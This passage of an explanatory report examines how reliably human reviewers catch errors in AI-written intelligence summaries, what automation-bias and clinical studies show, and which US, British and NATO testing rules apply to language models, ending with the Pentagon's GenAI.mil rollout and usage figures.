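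The article reports no independent scoring of either firm. MizarVision doesn't disclose its data sources, and a person familiar with its platform said it has no real-time access to American imaging satellites. Jing'an published what it called a recording of two B-2 stealth bombers communicating, then deleted it. US officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese firms could intercept such communications.

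Some analysts also pointed out that the operation in Venezuela surprised Beijing, which suggests that the firms overstate what they can do. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a company can count ships correctly without knowing what they are about to do, and officials may not have seen or believed its reports. In the firms' favor, MizarVision published detailed counts of aircraft at named bases, which others could in principle check against their own images.

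Readers can't work out an error rate from the published successes, because a firm chooses which of its findings to post, or from the total of 100,000 movements, which could include many misidentified civilian flights. To score such a service, an outside body would need all its timestamped reports for a period fixed in advance. It would compare them with the real positions of the ships and aircraft, and count the misses and false alarms as well as the hits. The US military has the best record of those positions but good reason not to publish it. A navy could run the test privately, or a firm could be scored on merchant ships whose owners agree to share their logs. Even then, a good score would be little evidence of how reliable language models are, because the article describes the firms' tools only as AI.

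## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The usual safeguard for a model's summary of a manifest, an image or a ship's track is a person who checks it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for intelligence work, reports nearly universal agreement that an analyst must stay involved. The protection this gives depends on how many errors the analyst catches.

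### The arithmetic of review

If 5% of a model's summaries contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of those, 1% of all summaries go out with an error:

share that gets through = error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 5% × 20% = 1%

The catch rate depends on the mix of errors, because some are much harder to see than others. If 4 summaries in 100 contain an obvious error, which reviewers catch 95% of the time, and 1 contains a plausible error, which they catch 20% of the time, the overall catch rate is the 80% above. A better model might make only 1 obvious error in 100 summaries but still make 1 plausible one. Its error rate would be 2% instead of 5%, but reviewers would catch only 57.5% of the errors, so the share of summaries with an uncaught error would fall only from 1% to 0.85%. Most of the errors that still get through would be plausible ones, such as when the model repeats a misleading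 intercept as fact and the reviewer believes it.

Reviewers may also become less careful when a tool is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people accepted more wrong advice from automation that was consistently very accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied.

A proper check also takes time, because it means reading the sources, which is much of the work of writing the summary. An analyst with 50 drafts might check 10 of them fully, catching 80% of the errors, and glance at the other 40, catching 20%. The analyst would then catch 32% of the errors overall, and 3.4% of the summaries would go out with an error. Checking all 50 fully would bring that back to 1% but use up much of the time the model saved. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) raises the same concern after finding hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers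 that three AI tools gave about supplied documents.

### How many errors reviewers find

Published catch rates, mostly from medicine, suggest that 80% is optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects several. In one study, physicians reviewing text with planted errors caught about a quarter to a third of them. If 5% of summaries contained errors, that catch rate would leave 3.3% to 3.8% of summaries wrong after review. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Catch rates also vary by reviewer and by kind of error. Twelve radiologists who looked for missing words in reports caught 62% on average, but individual results ranged from 42% to 92%, and a missing word is easier to notice than a missing fact.

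The review of open-source tools found only one directly relevant result for intelligence work. Expert reviewers judged fake reports on cyber threats to be genuine as often as they did real ones. The sample was only ten, and the fakes were meant to deceive, unlike ordinary model errors. The review also describes a carefully designed system of checkpoints for analysts, but the system's developers never measured whether analysts caught errors at them.

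### Bad advice about aircraft

Psychologists and political scientists usually study automation bias by asking people for an answer, giving them advice and seeing whether they change their minds. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the source was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong was random.

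Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate of changing was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. In the practice rounds participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of 5, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to listen to advice.

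Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8% of trials and the public in 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and attitudes to AI. This is encouraging, but military training may not be the reason, because the cadets were also volunteers, took part three years later and knew more about AI. The percentages also appear to include trials in which the person had already chosen the wrong answer. If so, people in both groups who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than these figures suggest.

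The opposite mistake, ignoring good advice, can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In the experiment, both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials with AI advice. Judging by the number of trials, though, this figure probably includes trials in which people kept their answer because they already agreed with the advice, so it is a poor measure of distrust.

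### Experts and wrong suggestions

Experts are vulnerable too, though their daily work is very different from looking at an aircraft for ten seconds. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those cases wrong. The researchers chose the error rate and simulated the product, so the result shows how strongly a suggestion can influence an expert, not how often this happens in a clinic.

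The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's advice moved an expert's estimate across the 25% threshold. It corrected a wrong judgment 29 times and overturned a right one 38 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Time pressure did not make experts overturn right judgments more often, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did. An analyst on a deadline may therefore be no more likely to accept a false claim, but may make a larger error after accepting one.

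### How wording and length affect trust

Readers are poor at judging from the wording of an answer whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the readers.

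The researchers then varied the wording. Readers gave much lower estimates for answers that began with "I am not sure" than for those that began with "I am sure". Longer explanations raised the estimates but did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Several paragraphs of background in a report may therefore lead readers to trust its central claim more than they should.

When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases in which the wording matched the model's token probabilities, readers judged the answers' reliability more accurately. The readers' own answers did not improve, because most knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An analyst who can open the manifest would probably gain more from a warning. But hedging helps only if it appears on the claims that are more likely to be wrong, and some current models express the same confidence in those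 claims as in others. The models in this study are old, so its figures are out of date, but readers probably haven't become much better at judging fluent text since.

*LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), a Howard University paper funded by the Office of Naval Research, examines the same problem in military settings. It presents a rating scheme and early results. The prompts included questions about whether an approaching object was a ship and whether to engage an enemy vessel or retreat. Reviewers rated 240 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as plausibility, usefulness for action and how clearly the answer showed its sources and assumptions. In 14.6% of cases, an answer scored high for overall polish but low for showing what it was based on.

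The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was lowest on whether an answer clearly expressed uncertainty, which suggests that one officer may miss a hedge that another notices. Nias and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real ambiguity in the answers, but vague rating instructions could also explain it. The reviewers rated how the answers came across, not whether they were factually correct, so the study can't show how many errors reviewers would catch.

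### Links from claims to sources

A link from each claim to its source should make checking faster. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when checking its answer was easier than doing the task alone. A link to the right line of a manifest meets that condition for a claim that a crate weighs 1,250 kg. It helps much less with a claim that a pump suits an enrichment plant, because the reader needs technical knowledge to judge that.

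Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested answers with linked sources on 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer with citations from a system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases in which only the doctor or only CORA was right at first.

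| Doctor's view of the cited sources | Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | Doctor right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Nearly all the doctors resisted a wrong answer when the sources didn't seem to support it, so a link that leads to nothing relevant is a useful warning. But most gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. In a cargo report, a link to a manifest line about "aluminium tubes" could similarly make a false claim about centrifuges more convincing.

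These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged which sources were supportive. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to rate its sources as supportive, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. It's also unclear how much of the overall improvement came from the links, because no group saw the answers without them.

Links also can't show what a summary leaves out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes an aid that points reviewers to omissions as well as unsupported claims. A similar aid for manifests could list the lines that were not used in the summary.

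### Showing where repeated runs disagree

If a model outputs "pump parts" in six runs and "centrifuge parts" in four, a reviewer who sees the split knows which claim to check first. The results on hedged wording partly support this idea, since readers were better at judging answers when they saw a signal of the model's uncertainty. The two-run check described earlier also exposed many wrong answers.

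The danger lies in claims on which all the runs agree, because a misread digit or a false intercept can produce the same wrong answer in all ten. The label "10 of 10 runs agree" may then reassure the reviewer, just as a citation that seemed to support a claim did. A display that shows only disagreements, and doesn't mark everything else as approved, would reduce this risk. Testers could compare the two designs by planting errors that repeat in every run and counting how many each group of reviewers misses.

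### A second reader who has not seen the summary

A second reader can write down what the manifest lists before anyone compares it with the model's summary. If each check independently catches 80% of errors, adding the second check reduces the share of summaries that get through with an error from 1% to 0.2%. Two people who read the same misleading document are not independent, but the second reader at least isn't influenced by the summary.

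Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* supports part of this idea, since people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before seeing it. But deciding first is not enough by itself. The doctors in the CORA study also recorded their own answers first, and in the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up their answer in 17. It would be safer to keep the second reader's answer as written and have a third person resolve any conflict.

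The main objection to a blind reading is that it repeats much of the work. An agency could reserve it for the central claim of any report that might lead to the use of force, which for the Chinese ship would have meant having one person read one manifest.

### Labels on AI-written text

A label could have told officials about the chatbot's role before they acted on a standard-looking report, but it may not make readers much more careful. The West Point cadets changed their answers about equally often whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. They changed them nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training. The experiment labeled advice about aircraft, not written reports, but it suggests that a claim about testing affects readers more than the word "AI" does.

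A label that describes testing can therefore do harm if the tests were poor. Readers learn little from a bare "AI-assisted" label once most reports carry it. Marking each important claim as "traced to source by a person" or "not yet checked" would show them which claims still need checking, provided the reviewers had really made the checks.

### People with a model and people without one

The argument for assisted work is that people make many mistakes on their own. In the CORA study, assistance corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 right ones wrong, and 37 of the 46 doctors improved. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with more mixed results. In the first, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, published in 2025, doctors with GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks but took longer. In the third,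 published in 2026, diagnoses improved whether doctors consulted the model before or after forming their own opinion.

Doctors with a model did not clearly do better than the model alone in any of these trials. The published rates imply that CORA also did better alone: it was right 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions that three doctors rated, compared with 82.6% for assisted doctors across all their answers. A fair reading is that human review lowers accuracy when the question contains all the relevant facts, because reviewers reject more good answers than bad ones. But an intelligence reviewer can do things the model can't, such as ordering an inspection or asking another agency.

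Professionals may defer to language models less in practice than laboratory experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers took this as evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text. But the notes could also have been indistinguishable because the doctors mostly ignored the chatbot, and the result doesn't show whether they would have noticed an error.

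Whether assistance helps depends on how good the person already is. The doctors adopted 64% of CORA's correct answers when they were wrong, and gave up 35% of their own correct answers when CORA was wrong. The approximate change in accuracy is then

change = 0.64 × P(person wrong, model right) − 0.35 × P(person right, model wrong)

By the formula, someone who is right 70% of the time gains about 14 percentage points of accuracy from a model that is right 88% of the time and makes independent errors. A specialist who is right 95% of the time loses about half a point when using a model that is right 90% of the time. Analysts may switch more or less readily than doctors, but the same model could plausibly help a newcomer and slightly harm an expert.

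An agency can test whether analysts catch the model's errors by giving them cases with known answers, with and without the model's summary, under normal deadlines. The cases should include real errors the model has made, since planted ones may be easier to spot. About 60 real errors would be enough to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points.

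## What the written rules require before use

No published American rule appears to require a general chatbot to pass a test before an analyst uses it to read a manifest, though classified rules may go further. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a detailed manual for testing AI, but it excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code, including language models). The department's advice on generative AI is largely optional, and its mapping agency designed its accreditation scheme for software that detects objects in images. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for finished intelligence reports, but not for the tools used to draft them.

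### The manual for operational tests

In an operational test, typical users try a system under realistic conditions before the armed forces field it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the procedure for these tests when a system uses AI. An operational test agency, separate from the office that buys the system, plans and runs the test. The programme manager, who is responsible for the purchase, must give the testers the training data and the model's technical details. For programmes on a special oversight list, the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves any exceptions.

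The manual is more demanding than most public benchmarks. Testers must keep a set of cases that the developers never see. These cases must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. Testers measure accuracy, recall (called sensitivity in earlier sections) and precision (called positive predictive value). They must also test the users, including whether users notice and react when the system behaves unexpectedly. After the system is fielded, testers must support monitoring, detect changes in the incoming data and make it possible to restore an earlier version.

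A cargo tool that had gone through all this would have known error rates, which nobody has for the chatbot in the ship case. But the manual's opening page excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. The glossary does define hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source supplied. A test based on that definition would miss a false intercept that the chatbot repeated accurately.

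The exclusion could also affect systems that the Pentagon buys as formal programmes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System during the Iran war. The manual's procedures suit an object detector in such a system, but not a language model that summarises the detections. The manual does require testers to evaluate the whole system with its users, so an official could argue that this tests the language model indirectly. The manual is even harder to apply to a chatbot that an analyst opens on a work computer, because it covers systems that the department acquires, not each new use of a general tool.

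Officials may also be able to waive the manual where it does apply. Kane and Chaudhry describe a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements unless they are set by statute. The manual is departmental policy, so the board could apparently waive much of it. The board can't waive the operational test that federal law requires before a major weapons programme goes into full production, but a chatbot licence is very unlikely to count as such a programme.

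In July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included the manual and recorded no changes to it. The promised extension to generative AI had therefore not appeared 19 months after the manual took effect. The department had a fair reason to wait in 2024, since a poor test can give false assurance, but that reason is weaker because it did not also wait to use the tools.

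### Advice on generative AI

In early 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave Scale AI a one-year contract to develop a framework for testing language models, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The company promised measures of model performance, real-time feedback for troops and test sets for military support tasks, such as organising the findings of after-action reports. That task is close to summarising intelligence, so the results would be useful here, but neither the test sets nor any scores seem to be public.

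That December the office released a set of assessments and tools, described in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The toolkit takes project leaders through each stage of development and adds 33 tools for risks particular to generative AI. One guide helps them decide whether generative AI is the right technology. For a cargo project, the answer might be to have ordinary software read the weights and a language model handle only the vague descriptions.

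The CDAO calls the toolkit a "technical resource". Project leaders carry out the assessments themselves, and nobody needs a waiver to skip them. An analyst who types a question into an existing chatbot isn't leading a project and has little reason to open the toolkit. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is also guidance rather than a condition of use. It covers the tests that engineers run while they are building a system.

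The status of the CDAO's advice became less certain on 18 November 2026, when the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programmes and partnerships will continue, according to the announcement reprinted in Soldier Systems' *Archive for the 'AI / ML' Category* (2026), but it doesn't mention the toolkit or any testing guidance.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO asked officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon had set out in a 2021 memo. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three didn't know whether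 anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The GAO's Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo rather than a department instruction. The division that teaches the tenets was authorised to hire 10 people in 2023 and had filled three posts by February 2026.

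The Pentagon has stricter rules for software written with AI assistance. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input and review it about as rigorously as code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used.

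These rules would require a review of a program that an analyst's team wrote with AI to sort manifests, but not of a chatbot's claim about what a manifest means. Officials could fairly easily extend the rules to intelligence by treating every AI-written claim as unverified until a named person has traced it to a source. A record of the model and version would also have shown which chatbot the analyst in the ship case used.

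### Accreditation of imagery models

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps for the armed forces, launched a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models in September 2024. According to NGA (2024), reviewers evaluate "the methodology and robustness" of a programme's procedures for developing and testing a model. The agency therefore judges how well the programme's own staff test the model.

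Such a review can show that a test set overlaps with the training data or contains no images of snow. It does not by itself set a minimum score, so a carefully developed model could be accredited and still count vehicles badly. A user would still need separate results for counting objects, locating them, and telling civilian buildings from military ones to judge an accredited model.

Another DefenseScoop article (2024) reports that the pilot was aimed at computer vision models. A general chatbot that an analyst asks about a satellite photograph probably falls outside the pilot, although it may be doing the same job as an accredited detector. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told reporters that he wanted anyone who works with the agency's AI code to understand that "we're staying principled", according to Federal News Network (2024).

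It is unclear whether the pilot has become a permanent requirement, or who could grant an exception if it has. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a general page about the agency's work, lists standards development as one of the agency's aims. If no rule requires accreditation before use, an office can field an unaccredited model without a waiver.

### What the White House withdrew and ordered

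One earlier rule came close to covering the ship case. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI and a framework for applying it. The framework prohibited agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs unless they warned readers of this. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026.

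The senators who wrote to Hegseth and Clayton criticised this withdrawal. But the ship episode reportedly took place in the spring, so the old rule was probably still in force and, if so, didn't prevent the failure. An analyst could also have argued that the rule didn't apply, because the report was based on a manifest and intercepts and therefore not "solely" on AI.

The new memorandum orders replacements. It gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex. The Secretary of War, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. White House officials review the methods, which are to be published "where appropriate", so they may exist but not be public. No public information shows whether they cover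 an analyst's use of a general chatbot.

### Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Director of National Intelligence in 2015, contains nine tradecraft standards for finished analysis. They apply whether a person or a model wrote the draft. Agencies grade samples of their reports against these standards, usually after the reports have reached readers, so the directive is not a test that a tool must pass before use. Special Operations Command is not a member of the intelligence community, though military analysts generally learn the same standards.

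The standard on sourcing requires a report to describe the quality and credibility of its sources. A report on a manifest should therefore attribute the cargo description to the shipper and mention that nobody has inspected the container. Another standard requires writers to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. For example, a report can state as information that the manifest lists aluminium tubes, but it should identify any claim that the tubes are for centrifuges as a judgment.

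For judgments about how likely something is, the directive prescribes these words:

| Probability | Words |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely, probable |
| 80–95% | very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain, nearly certain |

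Analysts may also state low, moderate or high confidence in a judgment, depending mainly on how good the evidence is. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. A sentence such as "We have high confidence that the ship is likely carrying centrifuge parts" breaks this rule.

### From standards to tests

The US Air Force has published a research question on how to test a model's reports against these standards, which suggests that it had no settled method. An automated grader that marked each report against the directive would mostly reward good form, because a model can easily learn to write "according to the shipper" or "we assess" as part of an agency's style, without weighing any evidence. Tests are harder to pass this way when the testers control the evidence.

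For sourcing, testers could write two versions of a case that differ only in the source of an intercept. The first source has direct access to the cargo, and the second is known to exaggerate. A model that accounts for source quality should reach a weaker conclusion in the second version and explain why. The testers would count how often it does so, and how often the passages it cites support its claims.

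Testers could check whether a model separates evidence from judgment by giving it manifest lines that leave the key question open, such as "machine parts, aluminium tubes". A report fails if it states as fact that the tubes are for centrifuges. Two people should mark each report independently, because officers may disagree about what counts as a clear hedge. In the Howard University study, reviewers agreed least on whether an answer clearly expressed uncertainty. If the markers often disagree, the marking instructions need to be revised before the scores can be relied on.

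Testers can check the calibration of the probability words by collecting every claim that the model calls "very likely" and counting how many are true, which should be between 80 and 95%. If 88 of 100 such claims are true, the real rate is probably between about 80 and 93%, and the model passes. If only 70 are true, the range is about 60 to 78%, and it fails. At 100 claims for each of the table's seven rows, a full test needs about 700 claims with known answers.

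The model should also use the words consistently. If it rates it "likely" that the tubes are controlled, it should rate it "unlikely" that they are not. Testers can ask both questions in separate conversations and count the contradictions. This test needs no ground truth, so they can run it on thousands of real manifests, but it doesn't show whether consistent answers are correct.

A system could score perfectly on these tests and still make many errors. The directive's strongest terms mean a probability of 95 to 99%, so one to five in every 100 "almost certain" claims should turn out false. The directive has no term for the level of reliability some officials have demanded of the machines.

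### How many cases a threshold demands

In 2023 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, asked for language models that were 99.999% correct. That allows one error in 100,000 cases, so demonstrating it would require a very large test.

Suppose a model's true error rate is p, and testers give it n independent cases. The chance that it makes no errors at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no errors can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, every value of p for which that result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

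(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n, or n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and most of the sample sizes in earlier sections come from it. The table shows the rule applied to several thresholds, on the assumption that a person needs ten minutes to check each case.

| Required correctness | Error-free cases needed | Checking time for one person |
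|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 60 | 10 hours |
| 99% | about 300 | just over a week |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 3 months |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 2.6 years |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 | about 26 years |

Martell's threshold therefore requires about 300,000 cases without an error. A single error would raise the requirement to about 474,000 cases. A model with a true error rate of exactly one in 100,000 would have only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 cases without an error. Even a model with a tenth of that error rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

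The cases must also be independent, which is hard to arrange. Testers could reach 300,000 by asking 300 questions about each of 1,000 manifests, but a model that misreads a manifest may get many of its questions wrong together. If ρ is the correlation between errors on the same manifest and m is the number of questions per manifest, the test is worth roughly

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent cases. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300,000 questions are worth about 9,700.

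The answer key can also contain errors. In the audit of tariff codes described earlier, the reviewers judged about 17% of the experts' labels wrong or faulty. Testers cannot detect one error in 100,000 with a key that contains far more errors than that. They also have to start the count again when the supplier replaces the model.

Requiring 99.999% accuracy is reasonable for a narrow task in which one mistake could kill people and software can easily check the answers. Nobody could show that a model met that threshold for intelligence reports in general, and human analysts surely don't meet it either. Anyone who sets such a threshold should also specify whether it applies to claims, answers or whole reports.

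### What testers can do instead

Testers can make the task narrower. If a model only has to copy the declared weight from a manifest and give the line number, a program can check its answer against the record, which makes it practical to test 300,000 cases. Good results would justify using the model to copy weights, but they would not show whether it can recognise centrifuge parts. That needs a separate test and probably a more modest threshold.

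Testers can also deliberately include more hard cases. Suppose 2% of manifests list goods with both civil and weapons uses, and testers can check 3,600 manifests. A random sample would contain only about 72 of these difficult manifests, so even if the model made no errors, its true error rate on them could still be as high as about 4%. If testers instead picked 600 difficult manifests and 3,000 ordinary ones, a result with no errors would lower that limit to 0.5% for the difficult manifests and put it at 0.1% for the ordinary ones. This works only if testers know which kinds of manifest are difficult, so the 600 won't include smuggling methods that are new to them.

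A procedure can be more reliable than the model it uses. Suppose the model is wrong in 1% of its reports, reviewers miss 20% of those errors, and a required second source fails to expose 5% of the errors they miss. Only 0.01% of reports would then be wrong, and testers could estimate each of the three rates with a few hundred cases. The checks have to fail independently, so the second source should be of a different kind, such as an inspection.

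An agency can collect cases before much depends on the results by introducing the model in stages. The model could first write reports that nobody acts on, while analysts work as before. It could then draft reports for analysts who check every claim, and later for analysts who check only the important ones. An office with 200 reports a day would have 3,000 cases in 15 days, but collecting 300,000 would take more than four years. The agency would still have to establish the truth in each case, because an analyst's report can be wrong too.

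Monitoring is necessary after the test because suppliers update the models, analysts find new uses for them, and shippers change their wording. Kane and Chaudhry argue that a single test is not enough for generative models. If an office thoroughly checks 60 randomly chosen reports a week, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one error that week if the error rate is 5%. At an error rate of 1%, the chance is only 45%, so the office should combine results from several weeks. It should also rerun a fixed set of difficult cases whenever the model's version changes, and be able to return to the old version.

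These methods can show where a tool fails and how often, but they cannot prove that it makes only one error in 100,000 reports. Their results are enough to decide that the tool may be used to sort manifests but not as the only basis for boarding a ship.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a broader rule, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. Staff must follow its first part. The publication covers AI throughout the ministry's work and, unlike the American manual, has no general exemption for generative AI. The ministry's main organisations appoint senior officers for responsible AI. Teams must assess a system's risks, send the most serious ones to higher levels for approval, test the system, and keep it under review during use.

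On paper, this puts a chatbot for analysts much more clearly within the rules. But the directive sets no common error rate that a language model must meet, so a British team still has to choose its own test cases and thresholds. Someone could also put an approved general chatbot to a new use without being noticed, unless the approval lists its permitted uses.

NATO has principles for AI but no binding test. Its 2021 AI strategy commits members to reliable and traceable systems, and the 2024 revision calls for a network of testing facilities and methods across the alliance. Under the reliability principle, AI applications should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them. A general chatbot has no defined use until someone limits it to one, such as extracting weights from manifests. Member states apply the principles through their own rules, so an ally that receives an American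 report drafted with AI can't assume that the model has passed any common test.

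## GenAI.mil and the speed of deployment

In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, almost everyone who works for the department, can use commercial language models. A year earlier, the department's new testing manual had excluded generative AI. No test of GenAI.mil's accuracy seems to be public, and the department's leaders have treated delay as a greater danger than error.

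### A chatbot for the whole department

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December with one model, Google's Gemini for Government. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), an article from the Pentagon's news service, describes employees who suspected that the pop-up invitation was a cybersecurity test. An email from Hegseth reassured them. He told all staff to start using the tool at once and wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

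Versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had announced its version almost seven months earlier, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Claude is not on the platform because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's case against Anthropic on 25 September, and the company asked for a rehearing in October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

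CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that users can upload files, ask questions about them and search the web. An analyst could therefore upload a manifest and ask what the ship is carrying. When asked how it could help the department, the tool listed analysing satellite images among its uses. A model's description of its own abilities is not a test result, and leading models still count objects in such images poorly.

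GenAI.mil runs on an unclassified network. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that users may enter sensitive information as long as it is not classified. Under that rule, they could usually enter a commercial manifest but not an intercepted message. The chatbot in the ship case reportedly drew on classified intercepts, so it was probably not this version of GenAI.mil.

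The department offers free courses on each model, and the site reminds users to double-check its answers but leaves them to decide how. By February, every military branch except the Coast Guard had chosen GenAI.mil as its main AI platform. That month, DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that users and experts were concerned that rigorous training and evaluation seemed to be missing before Hegseth told everyone to use the tool.

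In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez says that users can get a first, second and third opinion from the three models. Comparing one model's answer with another's may reveal a claim with no basis in the uploaded document, but not a mistake in the document itself.

### What the usage figures count

The department had only 80,000 AI users in December, according to its chief technology officer, Emil Michael (DefenseScoop, 2026). GenAI.mil had passed one million users by February, 1.3 million by 1 May and 1.6 million by late June, according to CDAO (2026) and earlier department announcements. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, describes another jump in September, soon after ChatGPT and Grok arrived.

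Most of these numbers count people who have tried the site at least once. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes the June figure as daily users, which is hard to believe because it would mean that nearly everyone who had ever tried GenAI.mil used it every day. The 1.3 million people who had used it by May had entered about 57 million prompts in more than five months. That is about 350,000 prompts a day, so most of those people can't have been daily users that spring.

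The department had released no error rates or accuracy assessment by June, according to The Next Web. If 1% of the answers to those 57 million prompts contained a serious error, that would be 570,000 bad answers. Many would have done little harm, since much of the work is routine paperwork, but usage figures don't measure how many people acted on a false answer.

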